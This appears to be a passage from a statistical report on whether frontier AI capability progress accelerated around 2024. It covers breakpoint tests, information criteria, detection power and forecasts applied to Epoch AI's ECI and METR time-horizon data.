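Developers have financial reasons to appear fast. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observed that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the site's scores. The Chinese developer Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and later announced plans to raise more money through a second listing in Shanghai. CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 using both its own tests and the company's reported results. If developers face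 more pressure to impress investors before a share sale, the advantage they gain from reporting their own results could also grow then.

A developer may prefer to appear slow when dealing with regulators and safety commitments. The Mythos Preview system card describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores but concludes that the model does not cross the threshold for a doubled rate of progress in Anthropic's safety policy, because Anthropic attributes the extra gains to causes other than AI speeding up research. Both statements can be true, but the second depends on internal evidence about causes, and Anthropic says it is less confident in this conclusion than it was for any earlier model.

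The same incentives can affect test settings. A developer could run its model at high effort with the best tools for its launch scores, and use a weaker setup for the tests that might trigger restrictions. If the launch announcement and the safety report include the same benchmark, an analyst can compare the model's score, effort level and tools in the two documents.

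## Statistical tests for a change in the rate

An analyst who has dated scores on one scale can test whether the rate of progress has changed. The usual method is to fit a straight line and a line with a bend to the same scores, then check whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would.

### From a straight line to a hinge

A straight line has two unknowns:

y = a + bt

Here y is the score, t is time in years, a is the score at the start and b is the yearly rate. A model's residual is the gap between its actual score and the line. The analyst chooses the a and b that give the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the sum of the squared residuals.

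A hinge adds one term:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

Before the breakpoint τ, the extra term is zero and the slope is b. After it, the slope is b + c, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. The two pieces meet at τ, so a hinge allows a change in the rate but no sudden jump.

The invented developer from the first section, whose rate doubled at month 12, scored 100, 105, 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150 at six-month intervals. The best straight line rises by 17 points a year and misses some scores by 3.6 points. A hinge at month 12 fits every score exactly, with b = 10 and c = 10.

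With real data, analysts don't know the breakpoint beforehand, so they try many candidate dates, fit a, b and c for each, and keep the date with the smallest RSS. They usually leave out dates near either end of the data, because one or two scores would determine a whole slope.

### Allowing for a level jump

A hinge fit can show a change in slope when only the level has jumped. The invented developer with the 8-point level jump, whose rate stayed at 10 points a year, scored 100, 105, 110, 123 and 128 in its first two years. A hinge at month 12 gives slopes of 11.4 and 18.2 points a year, a ratio of 1.6. After two more releases, which scored 133 and 138, the same fit no longer shows acceleration, but it gives 13.4 points a year on both sides of month 12, which is still above the true rate of 10.

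To avoid this, the analyst adds a term for the jump:

y = a + bt + d·s(t) + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here s(t) is 0 up to the breakpoint and 1 after it, so d is the size of the jump. This version recovers the true values for the same developer, with d = 8 and c = 0. The analyst should fit the hinge alone, the jump alone, and both together. If the jump alone fits about as well as the hinge, the data do not show that the rate changed.

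Adding a term for a jump at the breakpoint makes the new slope harder to measure. In a hinge model, the old trend fixes where the new line starts. If the model allows a jump, the new slope is estimated only from the scores after the breakpoint, and if there are only two, a line fits them perfectly, however large their errors.

### Epoch AI's analysis of December 2025

In December 2025, Epoch AI applied the hinge test to the ECI, starting from the 149 models and 17 frontier records described earlier. To reach back to December 2021, it included older models with only three benchmark scores, although every model on the frontier had at least four. It tried 5,000 breakpoints between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates.

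The best-fitting date for the change in slope was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. The hinge accounted for 96.5% of the variation in the record scores, but a straight line accounted for 94%. Any rising line fits a rising series well, so these percentages are weak evidence of acceleration.

A hinge also always fits at least as well as a straight line, since setting c to zero turns it into one. Epoch AI therefore used two measures that penalize extra parameters, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a least-squares fit to n scores with k parameters, they are:

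AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

Lower AIC and BIC values are better. The AIC adds a penalty of 2 per parameter. The straight line has two parameters and an RSS of 237, so its AIC is 44.8 + 4 = 48.8. The hinge has four parameters, counting the breakpoint, and an RSS of 138, so its AIC is 35.6 + 8 = 43.6. With 17 scores, the BIC adds 2.8 per parameter instead, which gives 50.4 for the line and 47.0 for the hinge.

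The difference between two AIC or BIC values converts into an evidence ratio, e^(difference/2). The AIC gives 13.5 to 1 in favour of the hinge, and the BIC gives an approximate Bayes factor of 5.7. These figures compare only two shapes, both of which could be wrong. They also depend on how severely the formula penalizes parameters when data are scarce. A standard small-sample correction to the AIC, which also counts the size of the scatter as a parameter, reduces the AIC ratio from 13.5 to about 2.

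Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. This method draws a new dataset at random from the old one, allowing repeats, then repeats the whole analysis on it many times. The 90% intervals were wide:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the breakpoint | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the breakpoint | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
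| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

In a separate bootstrap of the 17 records, the hinge had the lower AIC in 90% of 2,000 samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. These percentages overstate the support for the hinge, because a sample of 17 drawn with repeats contains only about 11 different records on average. Both formulas count each copy as new evidence, which favors the more complicated shape.

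The interval for the slope ratio has a similar weakness. It excludes 1, the value that would mean no change. But in every sample the search picks the date where a bend most improves the fit, so even data from a steady trend would rarely give a ratio of exactly 1.

### The cost of searching for the breakpoint

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a known date. It compares the RSS of one line through all the data with the combined RSS of separate lines before and after the date. The equivalent for a hinge is:

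F = (RSS of line − RSS of hinge) / (RSS of hinge / (n − 3))

For Epoch AI's records, F = (237 − 138) / (138/14), or about 10. If someone had named 8 April 2024 in advance as the date of the change, any F above 4.6 would have been significant at the 5% level, and steady progress would have produced an F of 10 or more less than 1% of the time.

But Epoch AI found the date by searching for the best fit. A random run of low scores followed by high ones can create a bend anywhere, and a search will find the largest. The ordinary significance threshold is meant for testing a single date, so bends produced by chance will pass it too often.

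The statistician Robert Davies studied this problem in 1977 and 1987. When progress is steady there is no breakpoint, so the usual theory, in which every parameter has a true value, does not apply. Davies derived an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of the whole search:

false-alarm rate ≤ p + (L/π)·e^(−z²/2)

Here z is the size of the best result in standard errors, p is its ordinary significance level, and L measures how much the test result can vary as the candidate date moves. L is about 3.8 for evenly spaced scores and a hinge search over the middle 80% of the period. A result of 1.96 standard errors would normally have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but with this search the upper limit on that rate is 23%. To lower the limit to 5%, the analyst needs a result of about 2.6 standard errors.

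Adapting the same approach to a small sample raises the false-alarm rate for Epoch AI's hinge from below 1% to roughly 4%, so the hinge only narrowly passes the usual 5% threshold.

In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how the largest of all the test results behaves in large samples. For a break in one coefficient, with a search over the middle 70% of the data, the 5% threshold for the squared test result rises from 3.84 to just under 9. Those thresholds assume data without a trend, so they do not directly apply to 17 rising records. Simulation is safer for such a short series. The analyst generates thousands of datasets from a steady trend, runs the full search on each, and counts how often the improvement in fit is at least as large as in the real data.

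### Other shapes that fit the same records

Epoch AI left the comparison of its hinge with smooth exponential growth for later work. The table uses Epoch AI's published scores to show the best fit of some other shapes to the same 17 records.

| Shape | Parameters | RSS | AIC | BIC | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 10.9 |
| Smooth curve (quadratic) | 3 | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 6, rising gradually to 16 |
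| Upward jump in December 2024 | 4 | 147 | 44.6 | 48.0 | 8.8, plus a jump of 7.3 points |
| Hinge in April 2024 | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 8.3, then 15.5 |
| Steady rate with a lost year | 4 | 89 | 36.1 | 39.4 | 15.7, minus 16 points after GPT-4 |

The hinge is only slightly better supported than an upward jump at o1 with no change in slope. The AIC difference of 1.0 gives an evidence ratio of 1.6, which is close to no evidence. The evidence ratio for the hinge over the smooth curve is about 3.5. Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025 were therefore evidence against one constant rate, but they were not enough to tell whether there had been a lasting change in the rate or a single jump, or whether the rate had changed suddenly or gradually.

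The model in the last row fits best, and it shows that the hinge's first slope of 8.3 averages a fast period and a stall. From DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the frontier rose at 14.6 points a year. It then gained less than one point in almost twelve months, until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. After that it rose at 16.0 points a year, close to the rate before the stall.

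This alternative also has serious weaknesses. Its shape comes from inspecting the data, so its AIC is biased in its favor. Four of the first five records fall within 97 days, and their scores are very uncertain (Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110). Epoch AI warns against relying on point estimates from before 2023 and reports that its conclusions barely change without them. But removing those models also removes the earlier fast period, so the series starts with GPT-4 and the stall. The records support the claim that progress was faster after April 2024 than in the year before, but they are much weaker evidence that it was faster than at any earlier time.

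The time horizon has the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results, fitted four shapes: a straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The straight line reaches a time horizon of 125 years in mid-2032 on average, and the quadratic at the end of 2029. The analysis did not include a hinge, because its main dataset began at about the time of the suspected bend. Adding the older models produced a visible kink that a single smooth curve could not fit well.

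### Records that are not independent

All these calculations treat the residuals as independent and equally reliable, but the residuals of frontier records are neither. A lucky record can keep later models out of the series, so the number and dates of the records depend on earlier errors.

The scores also share errors, such as those from a badly linked benchmark. The analyst may then count several consecutive scores above the old trend as separate pieces of evidence, although they have one cause. If neighbouring residuals had a correlation of 0.5, a long series would hold only about a third as much information as the same number of independent scores, and standard errors would be 1.7 times as large. The improvement from Epoch AI's hinge would fall from 3.2 standard errors to 1.8, below even the ordinary threshold.

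The reliability of the scores also varies over time. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for about three quarters of the hinge model's residual sum of squares. Ordinary least squares gives each of them the same weight as GPT-5, whose score is fixed by definition.

Bootstrapping the finished scores cannot correct for an error that all of them share. A better test would begin with simulated benchmark results for models that improve steadily. The analyst would then estimate the abilities, pick out the records and search for a break exactly as with the real data.

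### How long a real change takes to show

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a change that has actually happened. For a slope, it depends on the standard error:

SE = σ/√Σ(t − t̄)²

The standard error of a fitted slope is σ / √Σ(t − t̄)², where σ is the typical distance of a score from the trend line, t is each release date and t̄ is the average date. The sum grows with the number of releases, but it grows faster with the time they cover, so ten releases in six months give a less precise slope than five spread evenly over a year.

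In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, thirteen reasoning models set records between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, a span of 1.74 years. Their scores scatter around the trend by about 1.2 points, so the standard error of the old slope is about 0.65 points a year.

Suppose the rate then rose from 14 points a year to 18. The table assumes evenly spaced new records and a breakpoint that the analyst knows in advance. The standard error of the difference between the two slopes is √(SE_old² + SE_new²).

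| New records | SE of new slope | SE of difference | Rise in standard errors | Chance of detection at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 over six months | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 10 over a year | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 84% |
| 20 over two years | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.1 | over 99% |

After six months, the test would have only a 25% chance of detecting a real rise of almost 30% in the rate. The new rate would have to be nearly 23 points a year for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change that early. A report of "no significant acceleration" after half a year therefore doesn't rule out a large acceleration.

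These figures come from fitting the old and new trends as separate lines, which allows for a jump in level. If the lines had to meet at the breakpoint, and a new record arrived every tenth of a year, the rise would be 1.6 standard errors after six months and 3.0 after a year. Ruling out a jump helps a little at first, but it biases the estimated slope if a jump did occur.

The table is optimistic in other ways. It is based on ten records a year, but the industry set about seven, and at that pace a year's data would put the rise at 2.7 standard errors. An unknown breakpoint also requires a stricter threshold of about 2.6 standard errors, which lowers the chance of detection to roughly 10% after six months and 64% after a year.

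### Testing forecasts on later data

A complicated curve can fit past data well just by following the random errors in it. Comparing the curve's forecasts with later scores exposes this weakness, because those scores have new errors. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, a straight line fitted to the frontier up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's scores. The paper uses this cutoff as the hardest case because reasoning models appeared just after it.

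In its April 2026 comparison of curves, Epoch AI repeated such a test many times with expanding-window cross-validation. The first window contained only the earliest data, with at least four or five points for each curve. For the ECI, it ended in June 2024. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the window, predicted all the later scores, then added one observation to the window and repeated the process.

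Epoch AI measured each curve's typical error in forecasting the next observation and all observations within three, six, nine and twelve months. It chose six months as the main forecast distance before comparing the curves, so that it could not pick one that favoured a particular result. It also repeated the ranking after leaving out individual observations or a tenth of the daily data, to see whether another curve would rank first. It describes this check as approximate and not a formal test. The errors from different windows are also not independent, because the same late models appear in many of the forecasts.

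One of the curves allowed both a jump and a new slope for reasoning models, which avoids the weakness of a plain hinge. But someone forecasting in June 2024 could not have used it, because there were no reasoning models yet. Cross-validation measures how well such a curve predicts once a change has begun, so it can't establish that anyone would have predicted the change itself.

A forecast made before the new models exist is a stricter test. Epoch AI published a 90% prediction interval up to January 2027, based on the reasoning models released by June 2026. To calculate the interval, it refitted the trend to 500 bootstrap versions of the ECI and allowed for the scatter of individual models around each fitted line.

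Two later scores show how to use the interval. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's model. The trend line reaches 166 in late September, and that score is inside the interval on any date that autumn. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. At that time the trend predicted 168, with an interval from about 164 to 174, so the new record was at the upper edge of the interval.

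That is a warning sign of acceleration but weak evidence for it. A model should exceed the upper limit about one time in twenty by chance, and several strong models came out that autumn. Comparing editions of the index also adds error, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the data behind the trend and 162 in Lee's later figures. Even if the six-point surplus is real, it could come from a one-off jump or from the rate having doubled to about 28 points a year since June.

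### Bayesian changepoint models

A Bayesian changepoint model estimates the probability that the rate changed, instead of classifying the change as significant or not significant. The analyst first states how likely a change is, when it might have happened and how large it might be. The model combines these assumptions with the scores to calculate that probability, along with a range of plausible breakpoints and slopes. Because it averages over all the candidate dates instead of keeping only the best, it automatically accounts for the search for a breakpoint. It can also include the uncertainty of each score and errors that several scores share.

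When data are scarce, the conclusion depends on how likely the analyst thought each model was beforehand. Epoch AI's approximate Bayes factor for the hinge over the straight line is 5.7. An analyst who started out thinking the two equally likely would now give the hinge a probability of 85%, and one who started at 10% would now give it 39%.

The same arithmetic applies to the rise from 14 to 18 points a year. Suppose the measured new slope is exactly 18. After six months, the scores are only 2.3 times as likely under the new rate as under the old one, so a sceptic who initially gave the new rate a 10% chance would now give it 20%. After a year, the scores are about 77 times as likely under the new rate, and the sceptic would give it a 90% chance.

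Bayesian methods do not add information that the data lack. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also tried a curve in which the time horizon becomes infinite at a certain date. The estimated date stayed exactly where the prior assumptions had put it, and the paper concludes that the choice of curve also depends mainly on prior assumptions.

### Fixing the test in advance

Every choice described in the earlier sections gives an analyst another chance to find a break. They can include Pro versions or leave them out, start the series in 2021 or 2023, and use the ECI or the time horizon. Someone who tests 20 independent combinations at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Real combinations overlap, which lowers the chance, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing everything the analyst tried.

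Testing repeatedly as data accumulates makes false alarms more likely. For a simple average, testing at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data produces a false alarm about 19% of the time. An analyst who retests after every major launch and publishes once the result is significant increases the risk of a false alarm in the same way.

The remedy is to write the test down before the new data arrive. For example, an analyst could have announced in June 2026 that they would take the next ten record-setting models on the ECI, include Pro versions, rescore the old and new models in one edition, compare the new slope with the old 14 points a year, and publish the result either way. If the ten records covered a year, any new slope above about 16.2 would count as acceleration in a one-sided 5% test. If the true rate were 18, the test would detect the acceleration about 90% of the time.

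Waiting a year may be too slow for a safety decision. Sequential tests are designed for repeated checks and use a stricter threshold at each one to keep the total false-alarm rate fixed. Some add up how far successive scores exceed the forecast and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. A small but persistent surplus can trigger the alarm even if no single score is unusual.

### The Rosetta Stone detection experiment

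*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how quickly an ordinary hinge search could detect an acceleration in simulated data. In a typical setup, the researchers simulated 600 models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks that became harder at a constant rate. The models improved by 0.55 units a year until the start of 2027, and faster after that. The researchers tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores near 0% or 100%. They estimated the models' abilities from the remaining scores, fitted a hinge to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio passed a threshold.

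The method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The method detected a fourfold or eightfold acceleration at most slightly sooner than a doubling.

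The method also raised many false alarms. When the researchers simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If there were a 10% chance that the rate had doubled, and the method always detected a doubling, only 23% of its alarms would be real at the average false-alarm rate.

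Epoch AI's public summary of the paper says the method can "reliably detect" a doubling within two to three months but omits the false-alarm rate. The paper itself recommends using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. It calls the procedure "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggests borrowing better ones from research on time series and sequential testing.

The simulation was also easier than reality in some respects. Its noise of 0.05 units equals about 1.2 ECI points, similar to the scatter of real frontier records. But all 60 simulated models a year followed the same trend, whereas most real models are far below the frontier. If only three real records arrived in three months, the increase from a doubling of the rate, from 14 to 28 points a year, would be about two standard errors, even with a known breakpoint. The simulated change was also sudden, whereas a real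 one might be gradual, according to the summary.

On real scores, the method found a breakpoint in April 2024 and a slope ratio of 1.95. The threshold for an alarm was 2, so the method would not have reported the speed-up. With older models included, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

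## The 2024 speed-up and reasoning models

The best-documented acceleration in AI capabilities dates from 2024. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, and the most capable models have improved faster since then than in the preceding year and a half. Analysts still disagree about when the change began, what caused it and how far it extends beyond programming and mathematics.

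### Eight curves on four measures

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI looked for the change on four measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 added so that the series starts in March 2022 | Yes |
| Time horizon (version 1.1) | METR's tasks, mostly in software, on a logarithmic scale | Yes |
| Combined math index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and results from MathArena | Yes |
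| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | No |

Epoch AI built the last two indices for the study by applying item response theory to individual questions. It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first model, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
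| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for all others | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | Constant, or constant with one change |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
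| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI judged the curves mainly by their typical error in predicting scores up to six months ahead. The reasoning split performed best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the math index. Several other curves that bend upwards also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that progress sped up than it does for any particular curve.

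The word "reasoning" also covers several changes that arrived within a few months. Developers let models use more computation while answering, trained them to write out their reasoning, and relied more on reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI notes that these changes are correlated but not identical. A fit that only sorts models into two groups cannot show which change mattered most.

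### Why WeirdML shows no change

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that the test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such restricted settings, so progress there may not have sped up.

The second explanation is that WeirdML V2 has only about one year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. One ECI point corresponds to at most about two percentage points on WeirdML, so an error of four percentage points in a score is an error of two ECI points. By a rough calculation, if three record-setting models were spread evenly over that first year, the standard error of the early slope would be almost 3 ECI points a year. A rise from 6 points a year to 14 would probably still be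 detectable, but probably not a rise from 10 to 14.

WeirdML's creator has also converted its scores into time horizons, using language models to estimate how long each task would take a person. These time horizons doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with no visible change of pace in 2024. But the language models' estimates are guesses, and only a couple of the record-setting models came out before the suspected speed-up.

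If the first explanation is right, it limits what the other three measures can show. WeirdML tasks involve programming and are marked automatically, yet progress on them did not visibly speed up. Easy checking alone would then not be enough to speed up progress, and the acceleration would depend on what developers chose to train for.

### Two trends in the September 2026 update

The figures of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others come from Epoch AI's update of September 2026. Each is the slope of a straight line fitted to the models that set a record within their group when they came out. There are 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

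Epoch AI counted every model up to and including GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven named models such as o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It counted every later model as reasoning, which misclassifies some of them. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a separate reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November, but Epoch AI counted both as reasoning models.

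The error makes little difference. The July version of Kimi K2 scored 140.6, which would have been a record for non-reasoning models. Adding it raises the slope of the non-reasoning line from 6.4 points a year to 7.0. The reasoning line doesn't change, because Kimi K2 was far below the overall frontier.

The starting point matters much more, because the series begins with the stall after GPT-4. Without GPT-4, a line through the other nine models rises by 10.8 points a year. The slope of 6 points a year is therefore an average of a nearly flat year and a much faster one.

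### The dating problem

Epoch AI's December 2025 hinge fit placed the break at 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out on 12 September. The 90% interval ends on 19 August, which is also before that release. Reasoning models could not have set public records before their release, so either the estimated date is wrong or something else had already sped up progress.

The date could be wrong because a hinge forces the two lines to meet. Suppose that at date τ a new kind of model raises scores by d points at once and also increases the yearly rate by c points. If the new line is extended backwards, it crosses the old one at:

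crossing date = τ − d/c

A hinge can only reach the higher level by starting the steeper line too early.

For example, suppose a developer releases a model every three months for four years. Its scores rise by 6 points a year until month 24, when the new model gains an extra 5 points and the rate increases to 14 points a year. The lines for the two periods cross at month 16.5, 5/8 of a year before the change. The best-fitting hinge bends later, at about month 18, because the models from months 18 and 21 are still on the old line. That estimate is still almost six months too early, even though the scores contain no random error. The estimated slopes are nearly right, at 6.0 and 14.7 points a year.

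The ECI data look similar. On 12 September 2024, the September 2026 trend for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the one for other models is at about 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. The slopes differ by 7.8 points a year, so the lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. An April date from a hinge fit is therefore compatible with a change in September. The interval for that date ends in August, but this does not rule out a September change, because Epoch AI forced the lines to meet in every bootstrap sample.

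However, judging by the scores, non-reasoning models seem to have begun improving faster before September. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is a useful dividing point because Epoch AI fixes its score at 130. In the fifteen months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the frontier gained 3.8 points, or about 3 points a year. In the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5, non-reasoning models gained 7.6 points, or about 11 a year. Given the 90% intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the rate could be about 0 to 7 points a year in the first period and 7 to 14 in the second.

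A plausible reading is that ordinary models sped up during the first half of 2024, and that reasoning models then brought a jump of about five points and a further, smaller increase in the rate. The rate would then have risen by about a third when reasoning models arrived, from 10.8 to 14.2 points a year, instead of more than doubling. Reinforcement learning could have contributed to both changes, since developers can also use it on models that do not write out long reasoning. But the evidence for the first speed-up depends heavily on GPT-4's uncertain score. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its interval, near 121, there was no stall in 2023 and much less of a speed-up before September.

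### What METR's data add

Epoch AI reports that progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, about a month after the first reasoning models. The problem with the hinge affects this date less, because METR's older task suite shows no jump when those models arrived.

| Model | Release date | Time horizon on the older suite | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | Non-reasoning |
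| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | Non-reasoning |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | Reasoning |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 30 minutes | Non-reasoning |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | Reasoning |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes | Reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | Reasoning |

O1-preview's time horizon was only a quarter of a doubling longer than that of the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller gain than the old seven-month doubling time would have produced in the twelve weeks between them. A non-reasoning model then overtook it in October. The clearest difference is in pace, as the time horizon doubled about every eight months from GPT-4 to the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but about every four months from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5.

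The break in October therefore supports a link with reasoning models, but its exact date is uncertain. Epoch AI gives no interval for this break, and a 40% change in slope is harder to locate than a larger one. The intervals for individual models are also wide, such as 12 to 41 minutes for o1-preview.

Yearly figures suggest a gradual change. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that the time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, compared with about every 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, up to August. Most of the speed-up in these figures came in 2025, when developers were training successive generations of reasoning models.

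### A lasting change or a temporary climb

The simplest interpretation is that developers found a better way to turn computing power into capability, and that the new rate will last as long as they can keep using it. The reasoning models' scores follow a straight line closely, rising by about 13 points a year up to December 2025. From GPT-5.2 Pro that month to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the rate was about 15 points a year, though given the errors in those two scores, it could be anywhere from roughly 7 to 23.

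Alternatively, progress may have been fast only while reinforcement learning was cheap to scale. Suppose a developer spends 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on the rest of training, and increases that amount tenfold every year. After two years the two parts cost the same, and the total has only doubled. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five. From then on, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget.

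The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. If these gains depended on such rapid growth, progress should return to its old rate, though models would keep the gains they had made. After two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven, the time horizon would be about eleven times longer than it would otherwise have been.

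Analysts cannot tell these two interpretations apart during the climb, because both predict a steeper line. The size of past gains is only weak evidence. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt observed that reinforcement learning had grown greatly without causing any very large jumps. People had reasonable arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached only about two and a quarter hours. The extra training was producing steady gains rather than a sudden burst, which is consistent with both a lasting change and a gradual climb that eventually ends.

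### A gain in programming and mathematics

A third possibility is that the acceleration was real but narrow, since the three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

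Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 update. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this did not surprise him. METR also found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

These results show that models are weaker at such work, but not how quickly they are improving at it. Models could be far behind people at judging arguments and still have begun improving twice as fast in 2024. To find out, researchers would need scores on the same open-ended tasks from before and after the change. Epoch AI says its main constraint was a lack of benchmarks that can measure a wide enough range of models, and that it would like to add some from outside programming and mathematics. For now, the acceleration is well supported for easily checked work but largely untested elsewhere.

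### A fault shared by the measures

The last possibility is that the scales changed while the rate of progress stayed the same. As described earlier, Lewis argues that both the ECI and METR's suite moved to tests that separate models more sharply at about the time reasoning models arrived. The math index gives this argument some further support. Its only component from before 2024, MATH Level 5, has a discrimination 30% to 40% lower than the later ones. Lewis thinks the bend in the math index may be smaller than in the ECI, though this is only a tentative reading of a chart. If a fault in the scale caused the bend, a more uniform set of tests would show a smaller one.

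Models released at about the same time provide evidence against the strongest form of this argument. Between September 2024 and February 2025, developers released both reasoning and non-reasoning models, and Epoch AI scored them all on the same scale. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, while the best non-reasoning model released that month scored 135.2. The two came out within a week of each other, so a change in the tests over time cannot explain the gap. The gap may still be larger on tests that reward reasoning than on other work.

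A fault in the scale is more likely to distort the faster slope after 2024, because later models' scores depend increasingly on newer tests. For METR's data, two other possible faults look less serious. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would lengthen the time horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly change the doubling time. As explained earlier, correcting for the flat stretch of difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found would make the speed-up larger.

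### Did the pace fall back?

If the climb was temporary, the slowdown should be visible by now. Ord's estimate implied that cheap growth in reinforcement learning was nearly over by late 2025. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Some analysts fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons, measured in minutes. They placed its inflection point, after which gains should shrink, in June 2025. Eight months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about seven hours longer than Claude Opus 4.5's.

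The ECI provides the clearest test. The reasoning trend was at 155.8 on 1 January 2026. If the rate had then fallen back to 6 points a year, the frontier would have reached about 159 by 9 June and 161 by mid-November. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, which is above the forecast but within the uncertainty of a single score. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. Even with a few points of error from comparing different editions of the index, the November score rules out a full return to the old rate at the start of 2026.

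Forecasts based on the older time-horizon trend also proved too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reviewed a forecast made that January. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra forecast 24 hours in case the faster trend was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. In its November update, METR estimated that recent models had reached about a working week, or roughly 40 hours.

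These time horizons do not clearly show whether progress sped up. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, it would have reached about 31 hours by the November update, compared with about 56 hours if it had doubled every 129 days. The reported time horizon of a working week falls between the two, and it comes from a different set of tasks. The starting point is even less certain, because the 95% interval Cotra quotes for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

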